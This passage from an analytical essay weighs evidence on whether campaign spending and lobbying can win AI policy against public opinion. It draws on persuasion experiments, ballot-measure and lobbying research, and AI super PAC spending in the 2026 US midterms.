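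*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger collection of 617 advertisements, which the company Swayable had tested for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 146 experiments with about half a million people. The analysis included every eligible test, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that had failed. The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the less prominent races of 2020, and by 0.8 points in that year's presidential race. Independents moved somewhat more than people who identified with a party.

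Some advertisements were 50% better than average, but an advertisement's tone, messenger and emotional appeal did not reliably predict how well it would do. The researchers' simulations suggest that a campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing. Testing helps the richer side most, because it can show its best advertisement to more people.

### What does one persuaded person cost?

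*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* puts the effects in surveys at about 100 times those in the field. At that ratio, an advertisement that persuades 1.5% of people in a survey would persuade about 15 in 100,000 on television. For their simulations, Hewitt and colleagues used an earlier estimate of $200 per net vote for television advertising, from research by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw.

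Chen and colleagues compared the price of video advertisements with that of chatbot conversations. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. Support rose by about 13 points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. They used the 5-point figure to estimate the cost of each lasting change of opinion.

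For video, they assumed that showing an unskippable YouTube advertisement 1,000 times costs $50, and that it works only 1% as well as the video in their survey. Five cents per viewing, divided by a 0.05% chance of persuading the viewer, comes to $100 per person persuaded. For chatbots, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to: advertisements on Meta's platforms, the same advertisements with a $1 payment, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

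| Method | Cost | What the campaign gets | Assumed effect outside the survey | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements | $200 | One net vote | Taken from election research | Hewitt and colleagues |
| YouTube advertisements | $100 | One changed opinion on a policy | 1% of the survey effect | Chen and colleagues |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $74 | One changed opinion on a policy | The full survey effect | Chen and colleagues |
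| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 payment | $53 | One changed opinion on a policy | The full survey effect | Chen and colleagues |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $48 | One changed opinion on a policy | The full survey effect | Chen and colleagues |

The chatbot's lead comes mostly from the assumptions. The 1% figure for video was the lowest guess among 12 experts, and the median guess was 14%. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per changed opinion, while chatbot conversations would cost about $340 to $530 if they lost as much of their effect outside the survey. The chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models, so a newer chatbot might do better.

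Chatbots would also have trouble reaching enough people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and Chen and colleagues estimated that talking to all of them would win over 5,500 people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win over about 21,000, even on the pessimistic assumption.

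These prices are a rough guide to the cost of converting someone, but they can't be used to test the campaigners' claim because the researchers did not calculate separate prices for popular and unpopular positions.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, 70% of the public favours restricting AI and 30% doesn't. Reaching one person costs either side $1. Both sides have a persuasion rate of 2%, meaning a message wins over 2% of the people it reaches who were not already convinced.

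When the popular side spends $100 to reach 100 people, 70 of them already agree, so it can convert only the other 30. It wins over 2% of those, or 0.6 of a person, so each convert costs 1/(0.30 × 0.02) = $167. The unpopular side can convert 70 of every 100 people it reaches, so at the same 2% rate each convert costs 1/(0.70 × 0.02) = $71.

The popular side therefore pays more than twice as much for each convert. To pay less than its opponents, it would need a persuasion rate more than 2.33 times theirs (70 divided by 30). This threshold rises with the cause's popularity, from 1.5 times at 60% support to four times at 80%.

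Perfect targeting would remove the difference in cost. If each side knew who disagreed with it and could reach only those people for $1 each, both would pay $50 per convert. In practice, a campaign has to pay to find out who disagrees, and Kalla and Broockman point out that most voters do not answer surveys.

Assuming equal persuasion rates may be too harsh on the popular side, though. Support for restricting AI could be scored from 0 to 100, with people above 50 counting as supporters. If Coppock is right, a message moves almost everyone's score by a similar small amount. A message for restriction that adds one point would convert the people just below 50, and a message against it that subtracts one point would convert the people just above 50. These two groups should be about the same size even if most people are on one side, so the popular campaign would pay about as much per convert as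 the unpopular one.

The same thing happens if only undecided people change their minds. Both sides would then compete for the same people, about a quarter of the sample in Rethink Priorities' poll on a pause. The popular side would spend less per convert only if those people found its arguments easier to accept than the industry's. That may be true of AI, but a poll showing majority support cannot establish it, and experiments with AI messages are a better test.

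### Where does popularity save money?

The popular side's biggest saving is that it needs fewer converts. Given the opinions in the example, it would win a direct vote on restricting AI without converting anyone. Its opponents would have to cut support from 70% to below 50%. At a persuasion rate of 2%, they would need to reach every voter 17 times, at a cost of $17 each. Even this estimate assumes that the seventeenth message works as well as the first, that nobody forgets any of them, and that the popular side never replies.

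The popular side can also spend its money on activation, which means getting existing supporters to act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reaching one person costs $1 and that 1% of the supporters a campaign reaches will write to their representative when they otherwise would not have. The popular side has 70 supporters in every 100 people, so each letter costs it $1/(0.70 × 0.01) ≈ $143. The unpopular side has only 30, so each letter costs it $1/(0.30 × 0.01) ≈ $333.

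| Invented cost of one result | Popular side | Unpopular side |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a person | $167 | $71 |
| Getting a supporter to write a letter | $143 | $333 |

The unpopular side now pays 2.33 times as much, the reverse of the result for conversion. But its supporters may be more willing to act. Someone whose job or savings depend on an AI company has a stronger reason to write than someone who told a pollster that AI is moving too fast. If opponents of restriction are more than 2.33 times as likely as supporters to write when asked, the popular side loses its advantage here too.

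Campaigns find it easier to get supporters to vote than to change people's votes. In 2016, canvassers who worked with Kalla and Broockman raised turnout by nearly two points among the people they spoke to in North Carolina, or about one extra voter for every 50. Across the studies of personal contact in the last two months of a general election, the average effect on people's choices was 0.58 points, or about one changed vote in 170, and the true figure could be zero. A person who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it, but on these averages turnout work still adds more to the margin. Kalla and Broockman suspect that campaigns spend too little on turnout.

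The cost of getting people who already favour AI restrictions to act depends heavily on how important the issue is to them. Persuading one of them to vote may not add a vote about AI, because the issue ranks so low among voters' concerns that the person may still choose a candidate for other reasons. Writing to a representative about AI is a more specific action, but the number of people who would do it can't be estimated from turnout experiments.

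Campaigns can also use people's existing opinions to change their votes. In 2008, an abortion-rights group in Oregon surveyed voters to find those who shared its view. Many of them did not know that their Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The group sent a mailing about the senator's record only to the voters who shared its view. The mailing changed about four votes in every 100, one of the few clear successes close to a general election in Kalla and Broockman's collection.

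The Oregon group only had to tell voters who already shared its view on abortion that their senator did not. This is the best evidence that existing agreement can make persuasion easier, and an AI campaign could likewise tell voters who want AI restricted that their legislator doesn't. But the Oregon voters cared about abortion and understood the issue easily, whereas a voter who mildly prefers slower AI development may learn that a senator disagrees and still vote for the senator. The Oregon group also had to pay for a survey to find its audience, and voters who ignored the survey never got the mailing.

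### How long does persuasion last?

Most of the effect disappears within weeks. Coppock finds that a third to a half of it remains after ten days. The one study that followed people for 30 days found no further loss after day ten. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the effect fell from 13 points to about 5 in five weeks. At that rate, a campaign that pays $100 for each person persuaded on the day of the message pays about $260 for each one still persuaded five weeks later.

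Support gained through election campaigning can disappear completely. Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment in which television advertisements for Rick Perry, then the governor of Texas, raised his support by about five points, but the gain vanished within a week. In their own study in Ohio, canvassing in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the effect was no longer detectable by election day. The same canvassing programme did not raise support when it was run close to the election.

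The effects of persuasion fade, which helps whichever side people favoured to begin with. If industry advertisements win over some of the majority in June and those people drift back by November, the popular side has regained them without spending anything. Its opponents have to advertise late or keep advertising. But the popular side's own converts drift back too, so neither side gains much by spending heavily on conversion long before a vote.

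Activating existing supporters has an advantage here, because a later loss of enthusiasm doesn't undo a letter they have already sent. They may become less willing to write again, so a campaign that needs steady pressure on legislators will have to keep asking them.

### What happens when people hear both sides?

Most persuasion experiments give people one message and no opposing argument. In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman had people read different combinations of arguments about limiting urban growth and about letting a hate group hold a rally. When people read two equally strong arguments on opposite sides, the effects tended to cancel out. A strong argument generally beat a weak one, even when people read the weak one more often.

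This is fairly good news for the side with less money, because money can buy repetition, but repetition did not make poor arguments persuasive in these experiments. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault also found in 2004 that people who heard both sides were more likely to choose the position that matched their own principles. If caution about AI reflects people's values, and not just how pollsters word their questions, most of the majority who favor caution should still favor it after a well-reported debate.

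The order of the messages matters as well. In a second study, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks, and most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A well-funded campaign can respond to its opponents' rebuttals and still advertise on the last weekend before a vote, while a campaign with little money can answer an argument only once.

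## Can money win policy that most voters oppose?

An industry that cannot persuade the public may still get the policy it wants, because legislators make most laws and can vote against what most of their constituents want if they expect to keep their seats.

### What does a legislator charge for an unpopular favour?

Denzau and Munger (1986), in *Legislators and Interest Groups*, modelled lawmaking as a market. Interest groups offer campaign contributions in return for policies that make them richer, and voters offer their votes in return for policies closer to what they want. Legislators want re-election, which takes both money and votes.

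Suppose a company asks a legislator to add an exemption to a bill. The work takes time that the legislator could have spent on constituents, so it costs some votes even if nobody objects to the exemption. If constituents dislike it, it costs more. The legislator should agree only if the company's money, spent on campaigning, wins back at least as many votes as the favour loses. The smallest contribution that does so is the legislator's "supply price". In a simplified form:

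supply price = (votes lost for lack of time + votes lost to anger) × cost of winning one vote

In the invented example below, each legislator has 100,000 voters, and every $200 of campaign spending wins one net vote. The $200 figure is the previous section's estimate for television advertising.

| Invented district | Votes lost for lack of time | Votes lost to anger | Supply price |
|---|---|---|---|
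| Nobody minds the favour | 100 | 0 | $20,000 |
| 70,000 voters oppose it, and it costs the legislator the votes of 1 in 1,000 of them | 100 | 70 | $34,000 |
| 70,000 voters oppose it, and it costs the legislator the votes of 1 in 20 of them | 100 | 3,500 | $720,000 |

If the exemption is worth $100,000 to the company, it can afford the first two legislators but not the third. Denzau and Munger therefore predict that interest groups will look for legislators whose voters are indifferent. Voters in the third district deter the company from approaching their legislator, even though they have no lobbyist and may never hear about the request. So voters can be partly represented without organising.

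A pollster would find 70% opposition in both the second and third districts, but the third legislator's price is 21 times higher. In this model, public opinion protects voters only if some of them would vote on the issue. AI is probably much closer to the second district than the third, since so few Americans name it as an important problem. Opposition to a nearby data centre may be closer to the third.

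The price also depends on how effectively campaign money wins votes, and Denzau and Munger examined two extreme assumptions. In the example, if winning a vote cost $20 instead of $200, the third legislator's price would fall to $72,000 and the company could afford it. If advertising won no votes at all, no contribution could make up for the votes lost by angering constituents. The same arithmetic applies to threats, such as an AI or crypto super PAC's promise to spend against legislators who oppose it.

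Legislators' own convictions matter too, and a legislator with a very safe seat can lose 3,600 votes and still win. The company may also find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one, because passing a bill takes a majority in both chambers of Congress, including some legislators whose support is expensive to win, while stopping one may take only a committee chair whose voters aren't paying attention.

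### Can money win a ballot measure?

About half of US states let citizens vote directly on some laws, bypassing legislators. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber used surveys of interest groups and finance records from 168 campaigns in eight states to examine whether wealthy interests had taken control of this process. UC San Diego's *Well-Heeled Interest Groups Usually Don't Succeed in Buying Elections* (1999) reports that, among 57 measures from 1988 to 1992, voters passed 31% of those backed mainly by economic groups, such as companies and trade associations, and 50% of those backed by citizen groups. Economic groups spent about 68% of their money opposing measures.

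The contrast was sharper in California. PPIC's *How Interest Groups Use the Initiative Process in California* summarises Gerber's study of 31 initiatives between 1988 and 1990. Economic groups outspent citizen groups by $99 million to $33 million, but only 22% of the initiatives they supported passed, compared with 60% of those supported by citizen groups. Initiatives that citizen groups supported and economic groups opposed passed 64% of the time. Gerber suspects that heavy industry spending can backfire because voters take it as a sign that a measure is not in their interest.

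These figures support the common view that industry struggles to pass ballot measures, but they are weaker evidence that it can block them. California initiatives opposed by economic groups failed about 58% of the time, compared with 59% for those opposed by citizen groups. Most California initiatives fail anyway; *Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2010) found that only 43% passed between 1976 and 2004.

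Success rates are also a poor guide to the effect of money, because campaigns don't spend it at random. A measure that would make one industry rich attracts a lot of that industry's money and tends to be unpopular from the start, while an obviously popular measure can win with little spending. Expensive campaigns would therefore lose often even if every dollar helped, just as people in hospital die more often than people at home even though hospitals save lives. Gerber partly dealt with this by separating money by who gave it and adjusting for other features of each measure, but those adjustments work only to the extent that they capture how popular the measure was before the campaign.

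Gerber concluded that the evidence was a reason to reject the charge that economic groups buy policy at the ballot box. Stratmann (2005) disputed this in *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns*. In *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition*, Stratmann (2006) compared television advertising on California ballot measures from 2000 to 2004 with how each county voted. The method, two-way fixed effects, accounts for some measures being more popular everywhere and some counties being more inclined to vote yes on everything. It then tests whether a county that saw unusually many advertisements for a measure also gave it unusually many votes. Supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'.

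De Figueiredo and colleagues agree with that result but not with Stratmann's method. A campaign may advertise most where it expects a particular measure to struggle, and neither of his adjustments corrects for this. His data also cover only 18 initiatives, and television was only 38% of what groups spent.

De Figueiredo and colleagues studied 137 California initiatives. They estimated the effect of campaign spending using only the part predicted by the size and concentration of each industry's gains and losses. These stakes should affect how much each side spends without directly affecting how people vote, since industries can raise money but cannot vote. An extra $100,000 (in early-1980s prices) spent in favour of an average initiative raised its chance of passing by about 1.5 percentage points, and the same amount spent against it lowered the chance by about 1.9 points. The difference between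 the two effects could easily be due to chance.

This method also has a weakness, because an industry's stake affects votes directly if Gerber is right that voters distrust measures that benefit an industry. But that would make the industry's spending in support of a measure look less effective than it is, so it doesn't support the view that such spending is wasted. Spending had no reliable effect in presidential election years, which is a better reason for caution.

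Money can probably pass a ballot measure that starts far behind, at least if the subject is technical. California's Proposition 64, which limited lawsuits over unfair business practices, had 21% support in an early poll but passed in November 2004 with 59% of the vote. Many of the other 79% were presumably undecided, so this is not a case of money defeating a settled majority.

Ballot initiatives usually lose support during a campaign, so they need to start well above 50%. In de Figueiredo and colleagues' polling data, support fell by an average of five points but stayed above 50% when supporters spent more than twice as much as opponents. When opponents had that spending advantage, it fell by 11 points, to 40%. Initiatives that passed began with an average of 57% support among voters who had made up their minds. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 51% supported a pause on AI and 25% opposed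 it, which amounts to 67% support among those who had decided. That is a reasonable starting point for a state campaign, though a well-funded opposition could erase much of the lead.

### Does the richer side win in Congress?

Americans cannot vote directly on federal laws, so campaigners who want a national pause need Congress. According to Hall and Deardorff in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, interest groups spend more on lobbying Congress than on contributions and independent spending in congressional elections combined. They argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds. Lobbyists supply research, drafting and political advice that these legislators lack the time to produce. On this view, a rich group can help its supporters in Congress do more, while a popular cause with no staff may have many supporters there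 who do very little for it.

The best evidence on whether lobbying money wins comes from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes, for about four years. Most earlier research on lobbying had looked at famous fights or bills that reached a vote, so it missed the many efforts that went nowhere.

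The side with more lobbying money won on 52% of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. Neither measure predicted the winner much better than chance. According to the publisher's summary of the book, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

Part of the reason is that rich groups usually faced other rich groups, and both sides tended to include poor groups too. For example, telephone companies recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations to their campaign to abolish a tax on phone calls. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. In those 19, the side with more resources succeeded in six of the seven cases where it wanted to keep the existing law, and in five of the 12 where it wanted to change it.

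The fight over AI might resemble those 19 issues more than it resembles the average issue. Anthropic's money for Public First makes the fight less lopsided than one between technology companies and volunteers, but Anthropic does not support a pause. A campaign for safeguards might therefore get rich allies that a campaign for a pause may not.

Money mattered much less than which side wanted to change the law. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated each side's chance of getting what it wanted within two years, holding other things equal:

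| Side's resources compared with its opponents' | Chance of keeping the law as it is | Chance of changing the law |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| Strong (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |

A poor group defending existing law was more than twice as likely to succeed as a rich group trying to change it. After four years, resources mattered less for defenders and no longer mattered for challengers.

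The administration's position mattered more than money. A side defending existing law had an 88% chance of success over two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Challengers' chance of winning some change fell from 24% to 6% when the administration defended existing law. These estimates come from a few dozen issues under two presidents, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, Trump's opposition to a slowdown may be a bigger obstacle for AI campaigners than the industry's money.

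Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, returned to the 98 issues and found that business did much better than other groups when nobody opposed it. When it faced opposition, it was less likely than citizen groups to get what it wanted. Unopposed issues were rare, but the finding gives campaigners a reason to oppose business even in obscure fights over AI that they don't expect to win.

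### Does policy follow what most people want?

A side can win in Washington without public support. Unlike Baumgartner and colleagues, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page measured whether policy outcomes matched public opinion, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). For each of 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, they checked whether the government adopted the policy within four years. They compared the views of middle-income Americans, the views of those near the top of the income scale, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

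The views of middle-income people made almost no difference to which policies passed, after accounting for the views of the rich and the positions of interest groups. Policies that few rich people supported passed about 18% of the time, and policies that most of them supported passed about 45% of the time. Interest groups also had a clear effect of their own.

Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time, only slightly more often than the middle class. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that because the two groups' opinions are so similar, Gilens and Page's method could miss real influence by the middle class. Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that policy can end up close to what the middle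 class wants even if politicians listen only to the rich.

In a reply excerpted on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page accepted that some of the critiques were sensible but stood by their main finding. They and their critics mostly disagree about why policy matches public opinion when it does. If politicians listen only to the rich, ordinary voters lose whenever the rich disagree with them, even if such disagreements are rare.

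For AI campaigners, the answer depends on what well-off people want. Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest that a mild rule might satisfy both them and ordinary voters, while a halt could divide the two groups because it would sacrifice more innovation.

Gilens and Page also found, more worryingly for campaigners, that when 80% of the public wanted a policy change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Narrow majorities got the change they wanted about 30% of the time. Some of those proposals may have had practical problems that a survey question left out, but campaigners clearly can't count on 80% support in a poll to produce a law.

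### When does public opinion beat business?

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and managers' organisations mostly got the ones they wanted. Politicians and journalists deferred to managers' expertise, and informal committees did much of the work out of public view. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". But executive pay angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to act against managers' wishes.

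In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith reached a similar conclusion about the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every size and industry. He found that the issues that unite business, such as labour law, tend to be the ones that voters notice and parties fight over, so public opinion and election results had more influence on the outcome, even though business was united. Baumgartner and colleagues summarise his finding as showing that the Chamber was largely unable to get what it wanted. A narrow tax break for one industry is easier to win because few others are paying attention.

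In Baumgartner and colleagues' own data, policy was not significantly more likely to change on issues that got more attention from the media and government. This seems to contradict the idea that salience is decisive, but they measured attention in Washington, not how much voters care, and they counted whether policy changed, not whether it moved toward public opinion. Attention may reduce business's advantage without producing a new law, because both sides bring in more allies as a fight gets bigger.

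AI has features of both kinds of issue. The definition of a frontier model, or the size of training run that triggers an audit, is at least as technical as takeover law, and AI companies know far more about these details than most legislators. Job losses and chatbots for children are much easier to follow. A campaign could win the public debate over whether to regulate AI and then lose the less visible dispute over what the law covers.

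### What if the industry only needs delay?

Most demands to restrict AI require a new law or treaty, so their supporters must change existing policy, which is the harder position in Baumgartner and colleagues' table. After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy also have less work to do. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that they used far fewer lobbying activities than challengers did.

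Delay is especially valuable to AI companies because the technology keeps advancing while the law stays the same. A trade embargo that Congress fails to change is much the same a few years later, but if Congress fails to limit AI for a few years, companies may already have built the systems that campaigners wanted to prevent. For example, companies passed PauseAI's proposed GPT-4 threshold before any government adopted it.

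Long campaigns sometimes succeed. Of the 98 issues on which policy had not changed after two years, ten had seen a significant change after four. When policy did change, the change was significant in 27 cases and modest in 13. A campaign for a large change therefore has some chance of success, but its supporters have to stay active for years, and a burst of public attention like the one in September 2026 may end long before a bill reaches a vote.

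The industry sometimes has the harder job. Leading the Future wants national rules to replace state AI laws, which requires Congress to act. State laws such as California's SB 53 stay in force if a federal bill to override them stalls. Campaigners can therefore win this fight by delay, and they need only enough reluctant legislators to stop the bill.

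## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which both sides of the AI dispute spent heavily. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) called the spending "a real experiment" in whether this kind of money can sway races. Its results are hard to interpret because the groups chose where to spend, many of their advertisements did not mention AI, and one party won in a landslide. Neither of the two big networks asked for a pause, so the results can only be evidence about milder regulation.

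### Who spent what?

Leading the Future, which wants light national rules in place of state AI laws, began in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

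Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, received $1 million from Amodei, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit (WYSU, 2026) but stipulated that the money could not go to elections. The nonprofit opposes freezing state AI laws unless there are adequate federal safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so it can support friendly candidates in both parties.

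AI super PACs and some smaller groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

The industry's opponents outspent it, at least in the first half of the year. By late June, groups that favoured safeguards had spent nearly $28 million, while groups that favoured lighter rules had spent $22 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Hashim and Irwin (2026) calculated in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. It finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank. Because it kept much of its money, the elections can't show whether a popular cause can beat a much richer opponent.

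### The Bores race

About a third of the $79 million went to one race, the June Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, New York's 12th District. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary would in effect decide the election. One candidate was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the state AI safety laws that Leading the Future opposes.

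Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. With other groups included, AI-focused super PACs spent nearly $19 million on his side, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). He came a close second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

The candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat lost, but the winner, Lasher, was no friendlier to the group's cause. He had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had also failed, because it wanted to be able to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

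The better-funded side lost if only AI money is counted, but total spending was about even. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, put $10 million behind Lasher. With Leading the Future's $8.1 million, that makes about $18 million against Bores, roughly the same as the AI groups spent for him. Lasher was also the expected winner by the end. An earlier poll had put him third with 14%, behind Jack Schlossberg on 22% and Bores on 19%, according to AI Directory. No AI company spent heavily to elect Lasher, so his rise must have come mostly from something other than AI money.

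The race is also a poor basis for estimating the cost of a vote. At $200 per net vote, the estimate used earlier for television advertising, $19 million would buy 95,000 votes, but only about 90,000 people voted in the district's Democratic primary in 2022. Most of the later advertisements must have reached people who had already seen many others.

Above all, voters had no clear way to reject AI regulation. Someone who disliked the RAISE Act could vote against Bores, but the most likely alternative was another supporter of AI rules. So the result is weak evidence of whether Public First persuaded people more easily than Leading the Future did.

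### Did the threat work?

Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about deterring other legislators from writing AI safety bills. Kovacevich described its message to politicians as a warning that the industry would target anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input. Public First's message was that it would support those politicians. In Denzau and Munger's framework, Leading the Future was trying to make opposing the industry more damaging to a legislator's electoral chances, and Public First was offering to offset part of that damage.

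A threat like this can work without leaving evidence, because nobody sees the bills that legislators were too afraid to write. Bores lost, and that alone might deter a cautious legislator. But other politicians were not obviously frightened. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race in June after attacking AI super PAC money, even though the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). By October, general election candidates were trying to look more supportive of AI safety than their opponents, Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

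The attack also made Bores much better known. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports him saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, Leading the Future's money made AI a more prominent issue, which its opponents find hard to do themselves. The effect was probably small outside New York. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

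### What did the advertisements say?

Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Its only hint of AI was a mention of investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". Gober won the Republican nomination.

That winter, both networks' advertisements were mostly about immigration and health care and rarely mentioned AI, according to Political Bytes (2026). The simplest explanation is that both networks thought primary voters cared more about other issues, as the polls suggest. Avoiding AI doesn't by itself suggest that Leading the Future thought its position was unpopular, because Public First had the popular position and avoided the subject too.

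By autumn, many candidates were eager to talk about technology. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis from the news site Semafor quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before winning his Senate race.

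Some groups defended AI openly. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The advertisement appealed partly to party loyalty, and Coppock found that such party cues can push Republicans and Democrats apart. If more advertisements do this, the bipartisan majority for caution may not last.

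The Democrats' advertisements are better evidence than the election results that candidates risk little by attacking the technology industry. Candidates want to win, and in more than 130 races Democrats thought these attacks were worth paying for. They may have been wrong, since Hewitt and colleagues found that campaigns struggle to tell which advertisements will work. Much of the anger at the industry was also about data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, so the advertisements don't show that a message about losing control of AI would do as well.

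### Why did the spending fall after the primaries?

By late October, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election. Just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. The campaign finance experts and industry observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how much the public had turned against AI.

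Money also probably does more in a primary, where voters can't choose by party label. Kalla and Broockman's estimates suggest this, though their figure for primaries is imprecise. In North Carolina's March primary, Public First spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who finished the night a little more than 1,000 votes ahead with a recount to come, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). At $200 per net vote, that spending would have gained her 8,000 net votes. Even if the true cost per vote was several times higher, the spending could have decided the race.

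A network that understood this would spend early and slow down later even if nobody disliked AI, but it would not normally leave $20 million unspent in the closest races. Leading the Future also strayed from its purpose. It spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin.

Leading the Future's donors had also begun to back away. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were supposed to give a second $25 million in early 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the couple had no plans to give more and that he felt terrible about the distraction. Employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt to block AI regulation, and in July some of them promised a combined total of over $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. OpenAI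 said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September.

Persuasion experiments don't measure this backlash against taking an unpopular position. An advertisement may change as many minds per dollar as its opponent's, but its funders may face angry colleagues, customers or voters. In this case the pressure came largely from OpenAI's staff, who know and care far more about AI than most voters do. A company in a less idealistic industry might face much less pressure.

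In early October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented this as an admission of failure. But his remark is weak evidence about the effect of the money, because he spoke a month before the vote and had good reason to distance OpenAI from a super PAC that was upsetting his employees.

### What happened in November?

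Democrats won both the House and the Senate. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), they flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, and won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, who lost to Andrews. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $4.1 million, including their spending on her primary runoff. The table shows this race and some of the other competitive races White covers.

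| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future for Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from the Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from the Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Ricketts won |
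| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

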